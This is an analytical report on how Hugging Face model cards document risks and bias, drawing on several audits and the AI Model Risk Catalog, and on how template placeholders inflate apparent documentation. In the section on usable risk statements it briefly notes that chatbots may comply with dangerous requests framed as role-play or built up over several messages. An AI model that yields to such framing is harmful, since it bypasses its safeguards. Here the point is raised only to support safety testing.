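Removing placeholders appears to have made little difference to the figure for evaluation, which is 15.9%, compared with 15.4% of cards in the 2022 keyword search. The figure for risks, however, is about an eighth of the earlier one. This difference may be because training software can record test scores automatically, but a person has to think of the risks.

To examine who documents risks, Chakraborti and colleagues selected models of known size whose developers had also released the training data. Among these unusually open models, 7.9% documented risks and 23% documented an evaluation. The abstract gives the number of models as 7,902, but the analysis uses 7,092, which is almost certainly right because the paper describes starting with 7,093 models and dropping one outlier.

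### The fall between 2022 and 2024

Rao and colleagues ran the same search on Liang and colleagues' cards from October 2022 and reported that the share with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14% in under two years. The share with content in that section fell much more, from 13% to 2.1%. They don't publish this second comparison, but it can be calculated from their counts.

| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
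|---|---|---|
| Models | 74,970 | 765,973 |
| Cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk section of any kind | 5,546 or 4,546 | 64,116 |
| Risk sections without risk information | 367 | 54,448 |
| Cards with a substantive risk section | 4,179 | 9,668 |
| Share of all cards | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| Cards left after removing duplicates | 322 | 2,672 |
| Share of all cards | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The table has two numbers in one cell because the paper gives 5,546 risk sections for 2022 in one place and 4,546 in another. The larger number fits the published 17%, but the smaller one fits the subtraction (4,546 − 367 = 4,179).

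If 4,546 is correct, the share of cards with a risk heading barely changed (14.2% in 2022 and 13.9% in 2024), and the published fall comes from a typing error. If 5,546 and 367 are both correct, the share with content in 2022 was 16% instead of 13%. The share with content fell a lot in both cases.

The number of headings with nothing under them grew from 367 to 54,448. The first snapshot was taken before Hugging Face released its updated template in December 2022.

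The number of cards with a substantive risk section more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold. If all the cards from 2022 were still there and unchanged in 2024, only about 1.3% of the 429,070 cards added in between had such a section.

Rao and colleagues guess that newer models often derive from older ones and reuse the original risk sections. This could explain why so few sections are unique, without developers having become more careless. But a copied section still has content, so copying alone can't explain why so few cards have any risk content.

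A change in the mix of uploads could explain the drop, even if no developer changed their habits. As a made-up example, suppose that in 2022 the site had 12,000 cards from research groups, 30% of which stated a risk, and 18,000 from hobbyists, 1% of which did. The overall rate would be 12.6%. If by 2024 there were 18,000 cards from research groups and 442,000 from hobbyists, and each group stated risks as often as before, the overall rate would be 2.1%.

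Copying also inflates the 2022 rate. Each distinct risk section appeared on about 13 cards in 2022, but on fewer than four in 2024. A few accounts could have produced much of the 13%, for instance if one organisation put the same warning on hundreds of translation models. If each distinct section is counted only once, the share fell only from 1.0% to 0.6%.

Schölzel's figures are also consistent with a change in the mix of uploaded models. Among models with at least three likes, the share of cards with a risk heading rose, and that threshold would exclude most of the little-used uploads that increased the total. But these figures include placeholders and stop in September 2023.

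However, Liang and colleagues found that the filled-out rates for most sections, including limitations, were already declining before October 2022. Their analysis accounted for the type of model, such as language or tabular data, but not the type of developer. Something other than the new template must have caused this earlier decline, because the template did not yet exist. Separating the explanations would require following the same kinds of developer over several years, with placeholders removed, which neither team did.

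### Popular models in 2026

The newest counts cover only popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had what the team calls safety-specific fields. The team searched for keywords from a list of risks from NIST, the US standards agency, and counted a card under a category if it had even one match.

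By this method, 288 cards mentioned information security, 256 mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, and 183 (37%) mentioned harmful bias. It would be surprising if more developers had warned about weapons than about bias. Some of the matches may be false positives, since the card of a model for chemists or doctors could easily contain the matching words without describing a danger.

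Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, looked at cards more closely but sampled only 18 popular ones, from models on the site in February 2026. They found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. With so small a sample, the true share could be from about 41% to 87%. The category is also broad, so a card that only explained what the model is for would count.

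These rates are far above 2%, and popularity is probably a large part of the reason. In 2022, the 100 most downloaded models were already more than twice as likely as the average model with a card to have a limitations section. The gap seems to be between popular models and the rest, since downloads hardly matter among popular models. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relation between downloads and the number of safety-related keywords among their 500 models. In 2022, Bhat and colleagues also found no significant difference between the 100 most downloaded models and the next 270.

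None of these 2026 counts covers the whole site with placeholders removed, so the figures from mid-2024 can't be updated from them.

### AI bills of materials

One 2026 audit used AI bills of materials, which extend the software bill of materials to models. A software bill of materials is a structured inventory of a program's components and their licences. If someone discovers a security hole in one component, a company can search its inventories to find which of its products contain it. An AI bill of materials has fields for information such as training data, intended use and known limitations. It puts the information that people would read in a model card into a form that software can search.

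In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free generator from the OWASP GenAI Security Project to produce AI bills of materials for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator takes a model's name, collects what it can from the metadata, card and configuration files, sorts it into fixed fields and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.

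These were the results for some of the fields:

| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Serial number of the bill | 100% |
| Description | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |
| Metrics | 0% |

Gaps in documentation can't fully explain the zeros, although Erfan and colleagues treat the zeros as such gaps. A zero across 97,940 models would mean that no developer of a moderately popular model had ever described its intended use or reported a metric. But Wu and colleagues describe a section on intended use in the card for Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator, and thousands of other cards contain test results.

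It is much more likely that the generator never fills these fields, because it either doesn't search for the information or can't match a developer's wording to the field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear.

The 100% for required fields is no more informative. The generator fills in these fields, which hold details such as the bill's format and serial number, so every model gets 20 points for them. Nearly every bill also had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.2%) contained more than placeholder text.

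The 16.7% for limitations is close to the 17.4% from the 2022 keyword search, but this doesn't confirm either figure. The samples differ, and Erfan and colleagues checked only the descriptions for placeholders, so some of the limitations may be default text too. In their sample, limitations appeared for 49% of the models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, and for 7% of those with neither.

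### One card in eight audits

An imaginary card can show how much the count depends on the method. A student trains a model to sort hotel reviews into positive and negative, and uploads it with a card based on Hugging Face's template. The card has the heading "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" with "More Information Needed" below it. The model has 40 downloads and no likes.

Later the student replaces the placeholder with "This model may be biased." Later still, the student tests the model and writes that it correctly classified 94% of reviews in American English but only 81% of those in Indian English. The table shows how each audit would probably have treated the three versions if the model had been in its sample.

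| Audit | Would its sample include this model? | Placeholder | "May be biased" | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Schölzel | No, too few likes | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Chae and colleagues | No, too few downloads | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | Counts as a heading, not as content | Counts | Counts |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | Yes | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
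| Bhat and colleagues | No, too few downloads | "No" to all three ethics questions | "Yes" to discussion, "no" to measurements | "Yes" to discussion and measurements |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | Unlikely | Absent, or at most mentioned | Mentioned | Detailed |
| Erfan and colleagues | No, too few downloads | Depends on the generator | Depends on the generator | Depends on the generator |

The student's original card would have raised the share of cards counted as discussing risks or biases in a keyword search, and lowered it in an audit that removes placeholders. In 2022, when few risk headings had default text under them, the two methods gave similar results. By July 2024, the share for the whole site was 14% by keyword search and 2.1% with placeholders removed.

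The student's most useful change was to replace a vague warning with a measured gap of 13 percentage points. Only people who read cards by hand would notice it. It would not affect the results of either large audit from 2024, so the audits' figure of about 2% includes every card whose only warning is "This model may be biased."

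## What do the risk and bias sections say?

Most risk sections consist of short, general warnings, often that the training data or the model's output may be biased. Few developers report testing for the problems they describe, and most of their advice is too vague to follow. They also write much less about deliberate misuse than about the model's own faults. However, the best-known evidence for this probably exaggerates how much they overlook.

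### Common themes

Liang and colleagues sorted the content of limitations sections on Hugging Face in October 2022. Their software split each section into sentences and grouped the sentences with similar meanings. The researchers then merged related groups and named three themes:

| Theme | Typical content | All limitations sections | Those of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data limitations | Biased training data, or subjects that the data doesn't cover | 30.1% | 51.4% |
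| Model limitations | Maximum length of input, biased output, bias inherited from an earlier model | 27.2% | 54.0% |
| Disclaimers | Not for commercial products or medical diagnosis; whoever deploys the model is responsible | 11.6% | 89.2% |

The shares for all sections add up to 69%, and a section can cover more than one theme, so at least 31% of sections covered none of the themes. The software sets aside sentences that don't resemble enough others, which may explain some of these.

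Some warnings are more useful than others. One developer explained that a summary might leave out anything after the first 1,024 tokens of a text, so a user knows to split long texts. Another wrote that a model built on BERT, an older language model, might have the same biases as BERT, but didn't say what those biases are.

Disclaimers vary in the same way. A clinic can act on the warning that a model is not "a clinical diagnostic tool". But some developers say only that anyone who deploys the model must deal with its risks, leaving the reader to work out what those risks are.

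The 89.2% figure comes from very few sections (it matches 33 out of 37). Liang and colleagues suggest that developers add disclaimers because anyone can download and deploy a model from the site. But this is also true of little-used models, whose cards rarely have disclaimers. Perhaps developers with many users worry more about blame, or several popular models share one developer's standard disclaimer.

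Some warnings appear in the section on a model's uses instead. Developers warned against misuse or unsuitable uses in 8.1% of all these sections, and in 44.6% of those for the 100 most downloaded models.

### Test results and examples

Evaluation sections could supply the evidence that warnings lack, but most don't. Liang and colleagues found that 37.8% of these sections described the test data and 26.9% reported results. The results were mostly averages over a whole test set, such as an accuracy of 82%, rather than figures for separate groups.

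Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) examined the ethics text itself in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*. They took cards from the 2,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2023, added documents from GitHub, and searched both for words related to ethics. After removing near-identical texts and false matches, they read the remaining 265 documents. These are probably better than average, since most describe popular models and all discuss ethics.

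About half of the sections discussed risks from the model's behaviour, such as biased or offensive output. Of these, 75.3% only mentioned the risk briefly, 18.5% gave an example, and 6.2% gave test results.

Biased output was the most common concern. In 38.3% of mentions, developers didn't specify a type of bias. Gao and colleagues write that these mentions serve more as a disclaimer than as information for people building on the model. The type developers specified most often was gender (21.6% of mentions), followed by culture and language (15%), race (10%), age and religion (3.3% each), and disability (1.7%).

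Examples can be more useful than general warnings, and they take little work. The developers of T0, a language model, reported that it answered "yes" to the question "Is the earth flat?" The card for ALBERT, another language model, demonstrates bias with short pieces of code that readers can run to compare its predictions for sentences about men with those for sentences about women. An example proves that a problem exists but doesn't show how often it occurs.

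Developers gave advice less often than warnings. Gao and colleagues found recommendations for people building on the model in 28.3% of the documents, and judged 34.7% of these specific enough to act on. A common recommendation was to assess the risks of one's own product, usually without an explanation of how. More practical suggestions included filtering the model's inputs or outputs.

### The AI Model Risk Catalog

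The largest collection of developers' warnings is the AI Model Risk Catalog, which Rao and colleagues built from the 2,672 distinct risk sections they found on Hugging Face in July 2024. It lists 2,863 distinct risks, each linked to a specific model.

GPT-4o read each section and separated the risks from any advice on reducing them. It rewrote each risk as a phrase of up to 20 words that starts with a verb, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". It was instructed not to start with "potentially", so some phrases may sound more certain than the developers were.

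Software then removed repeated phrases, which left 3,588. GPT-4o sorted these into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from academic and industry publications. GPT-4o classified each risk three times, and the team kept a category only if it was assigned at least twice. Two of the researchers then went through the categories by hand and removed the remaining duplicates.

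GPT-4o chose the same category as human coders for 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and agreed with 83% of the existing human labels in the MIT repository. The team later reviewed the whole catalogue and judged less than 1% of the labels wrong. These figures are compatible because many risks fit two categories, and a reviewer may accept a label they would not have chosen. The shares below could therefore be off by several percentage points, but errors of that size would not change the overall pattern.

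Discrimination and toxicity make up 44% of the catalogue. This category consists of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (24%), toxic content (12%) and unequal performance across groups (8%). (The paper also gives 8% for toxic content in one place, but only 12% makes the parts add up to 44%.) Another 37% are failures and limits of capability, such as bugs, errors and texts too long for the model. Overreliance on AI and socioeconomic or environmental harm each account for less than 2%.

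These shares partly reflect the kinds of models on the site. About 62% of them are language models, which are well known for biased and offensive output. The shares would probably be different if most of the models were image or speech models.

Rao and colleagues also compared the catalogue with a smaller one from the 2022 cards. The share of risks about malicious use had grown fourfold and the share about privacy and security sixfold. These increases are uncertain because the 2022 catalogue had only 474 risks, with about five on malicious use and two or three on privacy and security. A more reliable finding is that discrimination and toxicity overtook failures and limits of capability as the largest category between 2022 and 2024.

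### Do developers overlook misuse?

Rao and colleagues compared the risks developers reported with 967 risks in the MIT repository, taken from 43 publications, and with the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents in January 2025. The database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or failed, compiled mostly from news reports.

| Category | Developers' cards | Researchers' publications | Recorded incidents |
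|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 40% with the next row | 27% |
| Failures and limits of capability | 37% | (see above) | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Malicious use has the largest gap between the risks described in model cards and the incidents that occurred. Most of these incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers have a "clear blind spot" for such harms, and that researchers also overlook them, but to a lesser extent.

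The gap may be smaller than it looks, partly because an incident usually has to reach the news before anyone can record it. A deepfake scam has a victim and a criminal, so it makes a good news story. When a model is slightly worse at sorting older people's job applications, the applicants may never find out. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this bias and rely on it elsewhere. They call researchers forward-looking for writing about socioeconomic harm more often than it appears among incidents, because such harms are slow and hard to trace. If incidents are a poor measure of how common socioeconomic harm is, they can't be a very good measure of fraud either.

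The categories also overlap, and humans labelled the researchers' risks while GPT-4o labelled the incidents and the developers' risks. When the team tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it put 32 risks, about 3% of the list, under malicious use that humans had placed elsewhere. Labelling could therefore explain some of the difference between 17% and 22%, but it can't explain the difference between 4% and 22%.

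A more important problem is that a card describes one model, while the incident database covers all AI systems, including the few kinds that criminals find useful. A model that sorts hotel reviews can't make deepfakes, so its developer has no reason to mention them.

The catalogue suggests that developers do mention misuse when their models make it easier. Models that accept several kinds of input, such as text and images together, account for about 2% of all the risks but 14% of those about malicious use. Based on these rounded figures, roughly 16 of the 57 risks listed for such models (28%) are about malicious use, a higher share than among incidents. The numbers are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers generally overlook misuse.

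Counting mentions instead of cards also makes misuse look rarer. If ten developers each listed nine technical faults and one way to misuse their model, misuse would make up 10% of the risks listed, even though every developer had warned about it. Gao and colleagues counted documents and found that 21% mentioned misuse.

Rao and colleagues say that for this comparison they counted every mention of a risk, including copies, for a total of 37,401. Yet the two largest categories have the same shares as in the catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks. This would be a surprising coincidence, since most cards with risk content contain copied text, so it is unclear whether the 4% describes all mentions or only distinct risks.

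The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that developers rarely warn about fraud. Of the misuses in the documents that Gao and colleagues read, 63.4% were about producing harmful or offensive content, 18.3% about disinformation and propaganda, and 11% about violating privacy. Fraud isn't one of their categories, though another may include it. In the incident database, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of all cases.

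Even a developer who notices a dangerous ability may not explain the danger. One entry in the catalogue, for a text-to-video model, is "outputs realistic faces", with no mention of impersonation, fake profiles or scams. To find out how common this omission is, a researcher could check how many cards for models that can imitate a face or voice include warnings about the scams people have committed with such models.

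### Vague and specific warnings

Bhat and colleagues found that even when developers covered a topic, they often gave very little information. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images, was an exception. It lists conditions in which the model may not work as expected, including objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden or cut off, and dark lighting.

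A shop owner who wants to count customers can check these conditions before installing anything. If people at the far end of the shop appear only eight pixels wide on camera, the owner needs a closer camera or a different model. The owner can also use the thresholds to decide what to test, although they don't show how often the model fails beyond them.

By contrast, a Salesforce card for a messaging product has almost nothing a customer can check. In its ethics section, Salesforce says it tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model". Bhat and colleagues point out that the company doesn't explain what it counts as demographic data, why it left the data out, whether the remaining data are biased, or how it checked for fairness.

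Leaving out demographic data doesn't prevent bias, because other information can stand in for it. For instance, a postcode can indicate someone's race, and a first name often indicates gender and age. To find out whether the product works equally well for everyone, Salesforce would have to compare its results across groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

Salesforce did much better with CTRL, a language model. It reported that outside organisations, including the Partnership on AI, had evaluated the model before release, and it described the steps it had taken to prevent misuse.

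The table pairs other vague statements with more specific ones. Both kinds come from the cards that Bhat and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Rao and colleagues examined.

| Subject | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable input | A "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", with no mention of whether it suits news, reviews or speech | A model that works poorly on images with "jpeg artifacts", the blocky marks left by compression |
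| Bias in results | Possible factors "include bias (gender, profession, race and religion)" | A table of a toxicity classifier's results by ethnic group, gender and disability |
| Training data | "There may be distributional bias" in the dataset | The data probably reflect the interests of the employees of Databricks, the company that made the model |
| Errors | The model "makes mistakes" | The model has trouble recognising one emotion, fear |
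| Reducing risk | Developers should do safety testing "tailored to their specific applications" | The makers of Bark, an audio generator, also released a tool that detects its output |

A specific statement isn't necessarily more alarming than a vague one, since a table of results could show that a model works well for the group the reader cares about.

### Forty-three ethical requirements

The studies so far describe what developers wrote, while *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) starts from what experts think developers should write. It compiles 43 requirements from 26 guidelines for ethical AI, three documentation outlines and earlier studies of model cards, and groups them under reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. The requirements range from explaining the quality of the training data to explaining how someone can contest a harmful result.

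They then read ten cards. Five came from a pool that earlier studies had praised, and five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the trending ones 11. All ten had information about training or test results, and six had some assessment of risk.

Puhlfürß and colleagues conclude that developers neglect three topics in particular:

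- **Explainability:** how the model gives reasons for its results, and for whom. None of the ten cards covered this.
- **User autonomy:** whether people know they are dealing with an AI, and whether a human can overrule it. None of the cards covered this either.
- **Fairness:** how the developers looked for bias and reduced it, and whether they involved the people affected. None of the ten met these requirements.

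The last result is compatible with the catalogue, where discrimination and toxicity are the largest category, because the two studies measured different things. Many developers write that a model may be biased, but very few describe how they checked.

The outline may partly explain the gaps on explainability and user autonomy. By the team's own coding, the outline that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, and none on either topic. Developers could therefore fill in every section and still leave out both. The outline does cover fairness, so it doesn't explain the gap there.

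Ten cards are too few to measure how common any of this is, and not every requirement suits every card. For example, whether people know they are talking to an AI depends mostly on the company that builds the chatbot, not on the publisher of the underlying model. The list of requirements is more useful for finding topics that cards omit than for scoring the cards.

*AI Transparency Atlas* found other neglected topics by scoring public documents about 50 models, including research papers and company reports as well as model cards. Software searched for information on each topic, and three language models voted on whether it was detailed, superficial or absent. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of 200 possible points for deceptive behaviour by the model, 124 of 200 for invented facts and 116 of 200 for child safety.

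### What makes a risk statement usable

Rao and colleagues argue that a risk statement should at least describe the situation in which harm could occur. Otherwise, a phrase such as "outputs realistic faces" could refer to many harms, some far more serious than others.

Chae and colleagues want developers to report what they tested and when the model's safeguards fail. They criticise warnings such as "may generate harmful content" because nobody can reproduce or check them. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request made directly, but comply when the user presents it as role-play or works up to it over several messages. A company that knows this can test its own product in the same way.

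They also want developers to disclose whether they trained the model on another model's output, since a model can pick up faults this way as well as through fine-tuning.

Together with the earlier findings on evidence and advice, these proposals suggest five things to include. For example, the student who built the hotel review classifier could expand on the measured gap between American and Indian English:

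| Element | What the student could write |
|---|---|
| Context | A travel site might use this model to rank hotels by their reviews. |
| Affected group | Hotels whose guests often write in Indian English could get the wrong rank. |
| Likelihood | The model misreads 19% of reviews in Indian English and 6% of those in American English. |
| Evidence | I tested it on 500 reviews of each kind, which people had labelled by hand. |
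| Action | Don't use it for ranking until you have trained it further on Indian English and tested it again. |

This takes five sentences, but the student had to collect and label 1,000 reviews to write them. Likelihood is the hardest part, because an error rate doesn't tell you the chance of harm. If errors are equally likely to raise or lower a hotel's rating, a hotel with thousands of reviews might keep roughly the right rank, while one with ten might not. The student can't know which hotels a travel site will list, so it makes sense to publish the error rate and let the site estimate the harm.

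Developers who can't run a test can still write something useful. The developer of a model that guesses people's personality from their writing warns on its card against using it for critical decisions about individuals in employment, education or legal matters. An employer who reads that warning knows not to screen job applicants with the model, even though it includes no figures.

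## What happens to the template's own text in published cards?

Most of the template's text in risk sections stays unchanged. Programs for training and uploading models create cards automatically, and about 83% of the risk sections that Rao and colleagues found in July 2024 still had the default request for information. Hugging Face has also tried pre-filled text, which fills the risk section but gives little information about the particular model.

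### How software writes a card

A developer can publish a card without ever opening it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for building and running models, includes a training program called Trainer. Hugging Face's *Sharing* explains how to upload a model from it. The steps are roughly these:

1. The developer writes a short program that names the base model, the data and the settings, and turns on an upload option.
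2. Trainer trains the model and records the settings and test scores.
3. The developer uploads the model with one more command.
4. The software writes a README.md with the settings and scores filled in.
5. Under the headings for which it has no information, it puts "More information needed".

RinKana's *opus_zh_en_finetuned*, a model that translates Chinese into English, has a card of this kind. The card lists the base model, the software versions, the training settings and three test scores to four decimal places. The sections "Model description", "Intended uses & limitations" and "Training and evaluation data" contain only the placeholder. The first sentence describes the model as fine-tuned on "an unknown dataset" because the software had no dataset name to copy, though RinKana presumably knew what the data were.

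RinKana apparently trained the model on at most 88 examples, since each pass through the training data took 22 steps with four examples per step. A user would want to know this, but the text doesn't mention it, so they have to work it out from the settings and a table of training results.

The scores are just as hard to use. RinKana's model scored 54.7 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale of 0 to 100. The base model's card lists a score of 36.1 on a public test set called Tatoeba. RinKana's card doesn't identify its test data, so the difference could come from better translation or from easier sentences.

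Developers can also upload a finished model without using Trainer. The software then has no record of the training, and the card is longer but contains less information. The card for mudit23's *test_model*, a text classifier, has 14 main headings and the placeholder "[More Information Needed]" 39 times, and even the base model field is blank. A sentence near the top explains that software generated the card.

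Cards like this one come from a template with named gaps, which a program can fill when it creates the card, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Cards*. Hugging Face's annotated template calls the gap for risks "bias_risks_limitations". A program can easily supply a licence or a model type, but ordinary training code contains nothing that could go in the gap for risks.

The automatic card also omits the annotated template's most helpful prompts, including its main question about risks and the optional prompts on societal impact. In mudit23's card, the only guidance under the risk heading is a hidden comment that the section should convey "both technical and sociotechnical limitations". The developer sees this comment only when editing the file.

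Developers can use the "Edit model card" button to fill in what the software leaves blank at upload, but they probably seldom do. Schölzel looked at a few repositories and found that the text of a card changed little once its developer had finished it. A preliminary analysis of the wider data also suggested that updates are rare.

### Facts that software can record

The table uses RinKana's card to show which fields software can fill and which need a person.

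| Field | Where the answer is | RinKana's card |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | In the code | Named, with a link |
| Training settings | In the code | Listed in full |
| Test scores | In the training record | Three scores |
| Training data | In the code, if the developer named the dataset | "an unknown dataset" |
| Intended use | In the developer's plans | Placeholder |
| Limitations | In further tests, if anyone ran them | Placeholder |
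| People the model could harm | In knowledge of how others will use it | No field |

Text about emissions is the clearest example of what automated tools can add to a card. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found in 2022, 374 contained the words "Model Trained Using AutoNLP" and another 168 contained "Model Trained Using AutoTrain". AutoNLP and AutoTrain are Hugging Face tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card. Together, these 542 sections make up 84.8% of the total, and their text matched the tools' template exactly.

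The remaining 97 sections appear in 0.3% of the cards in the study, so hardly any cards would have mentioned emissions without the two tools. The share of cards with an environmental section was also rising, while the shares with most other sections were falling. Liang and colleagues welcomed the tools for making developers more aware of their models' carbon footprint. A developer who never looks at the card won't become more aware, but the card's readers still get the information.

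The environmental section of mudit23's card links to an online calculator for estimating emissions. Below the link, the fields for hardware, hours of use, cloud provider, region and carbon emitted are blank. A search for "carbon emissions" would match both this card and one that reports a measured figure.

Software can measure some risks too. In *Add "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section to model card*, giskard-bot posted a risk section generated from an automated scan of a model, for the owner to accept or reject. The post warns that the scan may have produced false positives. A scan can find inputs on which a model fails, but someone still has to decide which failures matter and to whom.

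### Hugging Face's suggested sentences

Hugging Face knew from its 2022 survey of eight people that the sections on risks and uses were hard to write. In comments included in its *Appendix*, one respondent disliked empty cards, another complained that good ones take a long time, and a third disliked "writing them lol bless you".

The time needed to write detailed cards is a real obstacle. Liang and colleagues report that a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research needed about 40 minutes per card to write them for 42 popular models. At that rate, 200 cards would take about 133 hours.

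The survey is weaker evidence of what people want to read. Respondents ranked the risk section second in reading order, but Hugging Face also reports that their rankings stayed close to the order in which the survey listed the sections, so they may have just followed the list. Their view that the section is hard to write is less affected by this problem, and it is consistent with the number of developers who leave the section blank.

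Hugging Face gave developers suggested text for the risk section. To write it, the team collected the sections on limitations and bias from cards across the site (few had a section on risks), grouped them by type of model, and looked for the wording that recurred most and came from models with many downloads. It also took suggestions from researchers. The resulting text went into the *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool*, a web form with a separate page for each part of the card. Developers who chose a type of model got text for that type, and the others got a general default.

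This method favours sentences that suit many models. Many developers can copy "may produce biased output" because it applies to almost any language model, but "fails on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels" would be wrong for most other models. Choosing by popularity also reinforces itself, because each developer who accepts a suggestion makes it more common. The researchers' suggestions may have offset this somewhat, but Hugging Face doesn't explain how it combined them with the existing text.

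A suggestion could still help a developer who would otherwise write nothing. It might remind them to consider bias, and they could then replace it with something specific. But using a fluent general warning instead of a placeholder makes the section look finished, both to the developer and to anyone reading the card.

### Did the suggestions lead to more cards?

Hugging Face used its templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models. It says the suggested text made it easy for newcomers to create a card, which "increased the number of model cards created", but it gives no count from before or after.

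The claim is hard to accept as a finding because it appears in the guidebook Hugging Face published to launch the writing tool in December 2022, when outsiders had had little or no time to use the tool. Perhaps the company meant the 200 cards it had generated itself. Those could have increased the total only slightly, since more than 32,000 cards already existed and popular models were the most likely to have one.

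The number of cards grew afterwards, but it would have grown anyway. Liang and colleagues calculated that the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks in 2022. The share of models with a card, which is a better test, rose from 43% in October 2022 to 60% in July 2024.

Automatically generated cards contributed to this rise, and the writing tool may have too. Without the cards whose risk section Rao and colleagues found unedited, the share in 2024 would have been 53%. That figure is only a rough indication of how many cards people wrote, because developers may have written other parts of some excluded cards, and software generated some of the remaining ones.

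Among models with at least three likes in Schölzel's data, the share with a card stayed just under 90% from December 2020 to September 2023, with no jump after the launch. This is a weak test because the suggestions were partly for people who had never made a card, and a beginner's model is unlikely to get three likes. The share was also already so high that it had little room to rise.

Cards in this group became longer from about mid-2023. Schölzel mentions the new tool and templates as a possible cause but doesn't commit to it. Even if they were the cause, length would be a poor measure of quality, because pre-filled text makes a card longer without the developer adding anything.

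The claim is therefore plausible but unproven. To test it, Hugging Face could have offered the suggestions to a random half of new users, then compared how many in each half published a card and how many edited the suggested text.

### Warnings copied from the base model

RinKana's base model, Helsinki-NLP's *opus-mt-zh-en*, comes from a language technology group at the University of Helsinki and had 184,269 downloads in a month. Its card has a section called "Risks, Limitations and Biases", which opens with a warning, in capitals, that the content is disturbing and offensive. The rest of the section contains only a sentence saying that researchers have studied bias in language models, with references to two papers, and a link to details of the dataset.

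The section contains nothing disturbing and nothing about translation. A useful warning might have explained that Chinese sentences often leave out the subject, so a translator into English has to supply "he", "she" or "they". If the model usually writes "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses, a translated reference letter could get the person's gender wrong.

The text probably came from Hugging Face, not from the people who built the model. In *Building out the model card*, Marissa, one of two Hugging Face interns working on model cards, offered the Helsinki group some optional additions on behalf of both. According to the history of Helsinki-NLP's files, the other intern, Ezi, edited a proposed version of the card. At least one older template on the site also had the same content warning prefilled above a placeholder. That would explain how a section can warn of offensive material it doesn't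 contain.

Other developers have since reused the model, but not all of their cards include the warning. Algmon copied the card and changed the developer's name, but kept the risk section, including the content warning. carua's *opus-mt-zh-en* has no risk section, only a link to the original. RinKana's card has the placeholder and, because of its metadata, a link to the base model.

Linking to the Helsinki group's card is a reasonable choice for carua, who converted the model to a format that runs in a web browser. Conversion is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a warning about the original should still apply. If the Helsinki group improves its card, carua's readers will see the new version, while Algmon's readers will still see the old one.

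Fine-tuning is different because it is meant to change how the model behaves. Some warnings still remain true. If a model can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, further training normally won't change that, so copying the warning is safe and useful to users. Warnings about the original training data also remain partly true, since the model has still learned from that data.

Inherited text about bias can't show whether fine-tuning changed a model's bias. Suppose a base model translates 100 sentences about nurses whose gender is unstated, and chooses "she" in 80 of them. After someone fine-tunes it on hospital records, it might choose "she" in 55, 80 or 98. "This model may have the same biases as the base model" would be a reasonable warning before the test in all three cases. Only testing the fine-tuned model on the same sentences would show which number is correct.

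Fine-tuning can also create faults that the original developers could not have known about. A model fine-tuned on a few dozen sentences from business letters may get better at letters and worse at recipes. The base model's card can't cover this, and neither can RinKana's while the data remain "unknown".

A reader looking for the risks of RinKana's model can follow the link to the Helsinki card and go from there to two papers about language models in general. Neither the cards nor the papers describe how this model, or the one it came from, goes wrong.

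### How an empty risk heading misleads

Default text gives thousands of cards the same headings in the same order, but it improves their content mainly where software can insert a fact. As a result, documentation can look better than it is.

When a model has no card, Hugging Face displays "No model card", which is hard to misread. mudit23's entry instead has a full outline, including sections on bias and risks and on evaluation. A visitor who skims the headings could assume that someone had considered these subjects. Even a careful visitor can't tell what "More Information Needed" means in the risk section. The developer may have looked for problems and found none, may know of some and not have written them down, or may never have seen the question.

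The "Recommendations" field in the same card is more misleading because it contains a complete sentence. It says that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model", but the card doesn't name any. The sentence has no brackets around it, so a reader may not realise it is part of the template.

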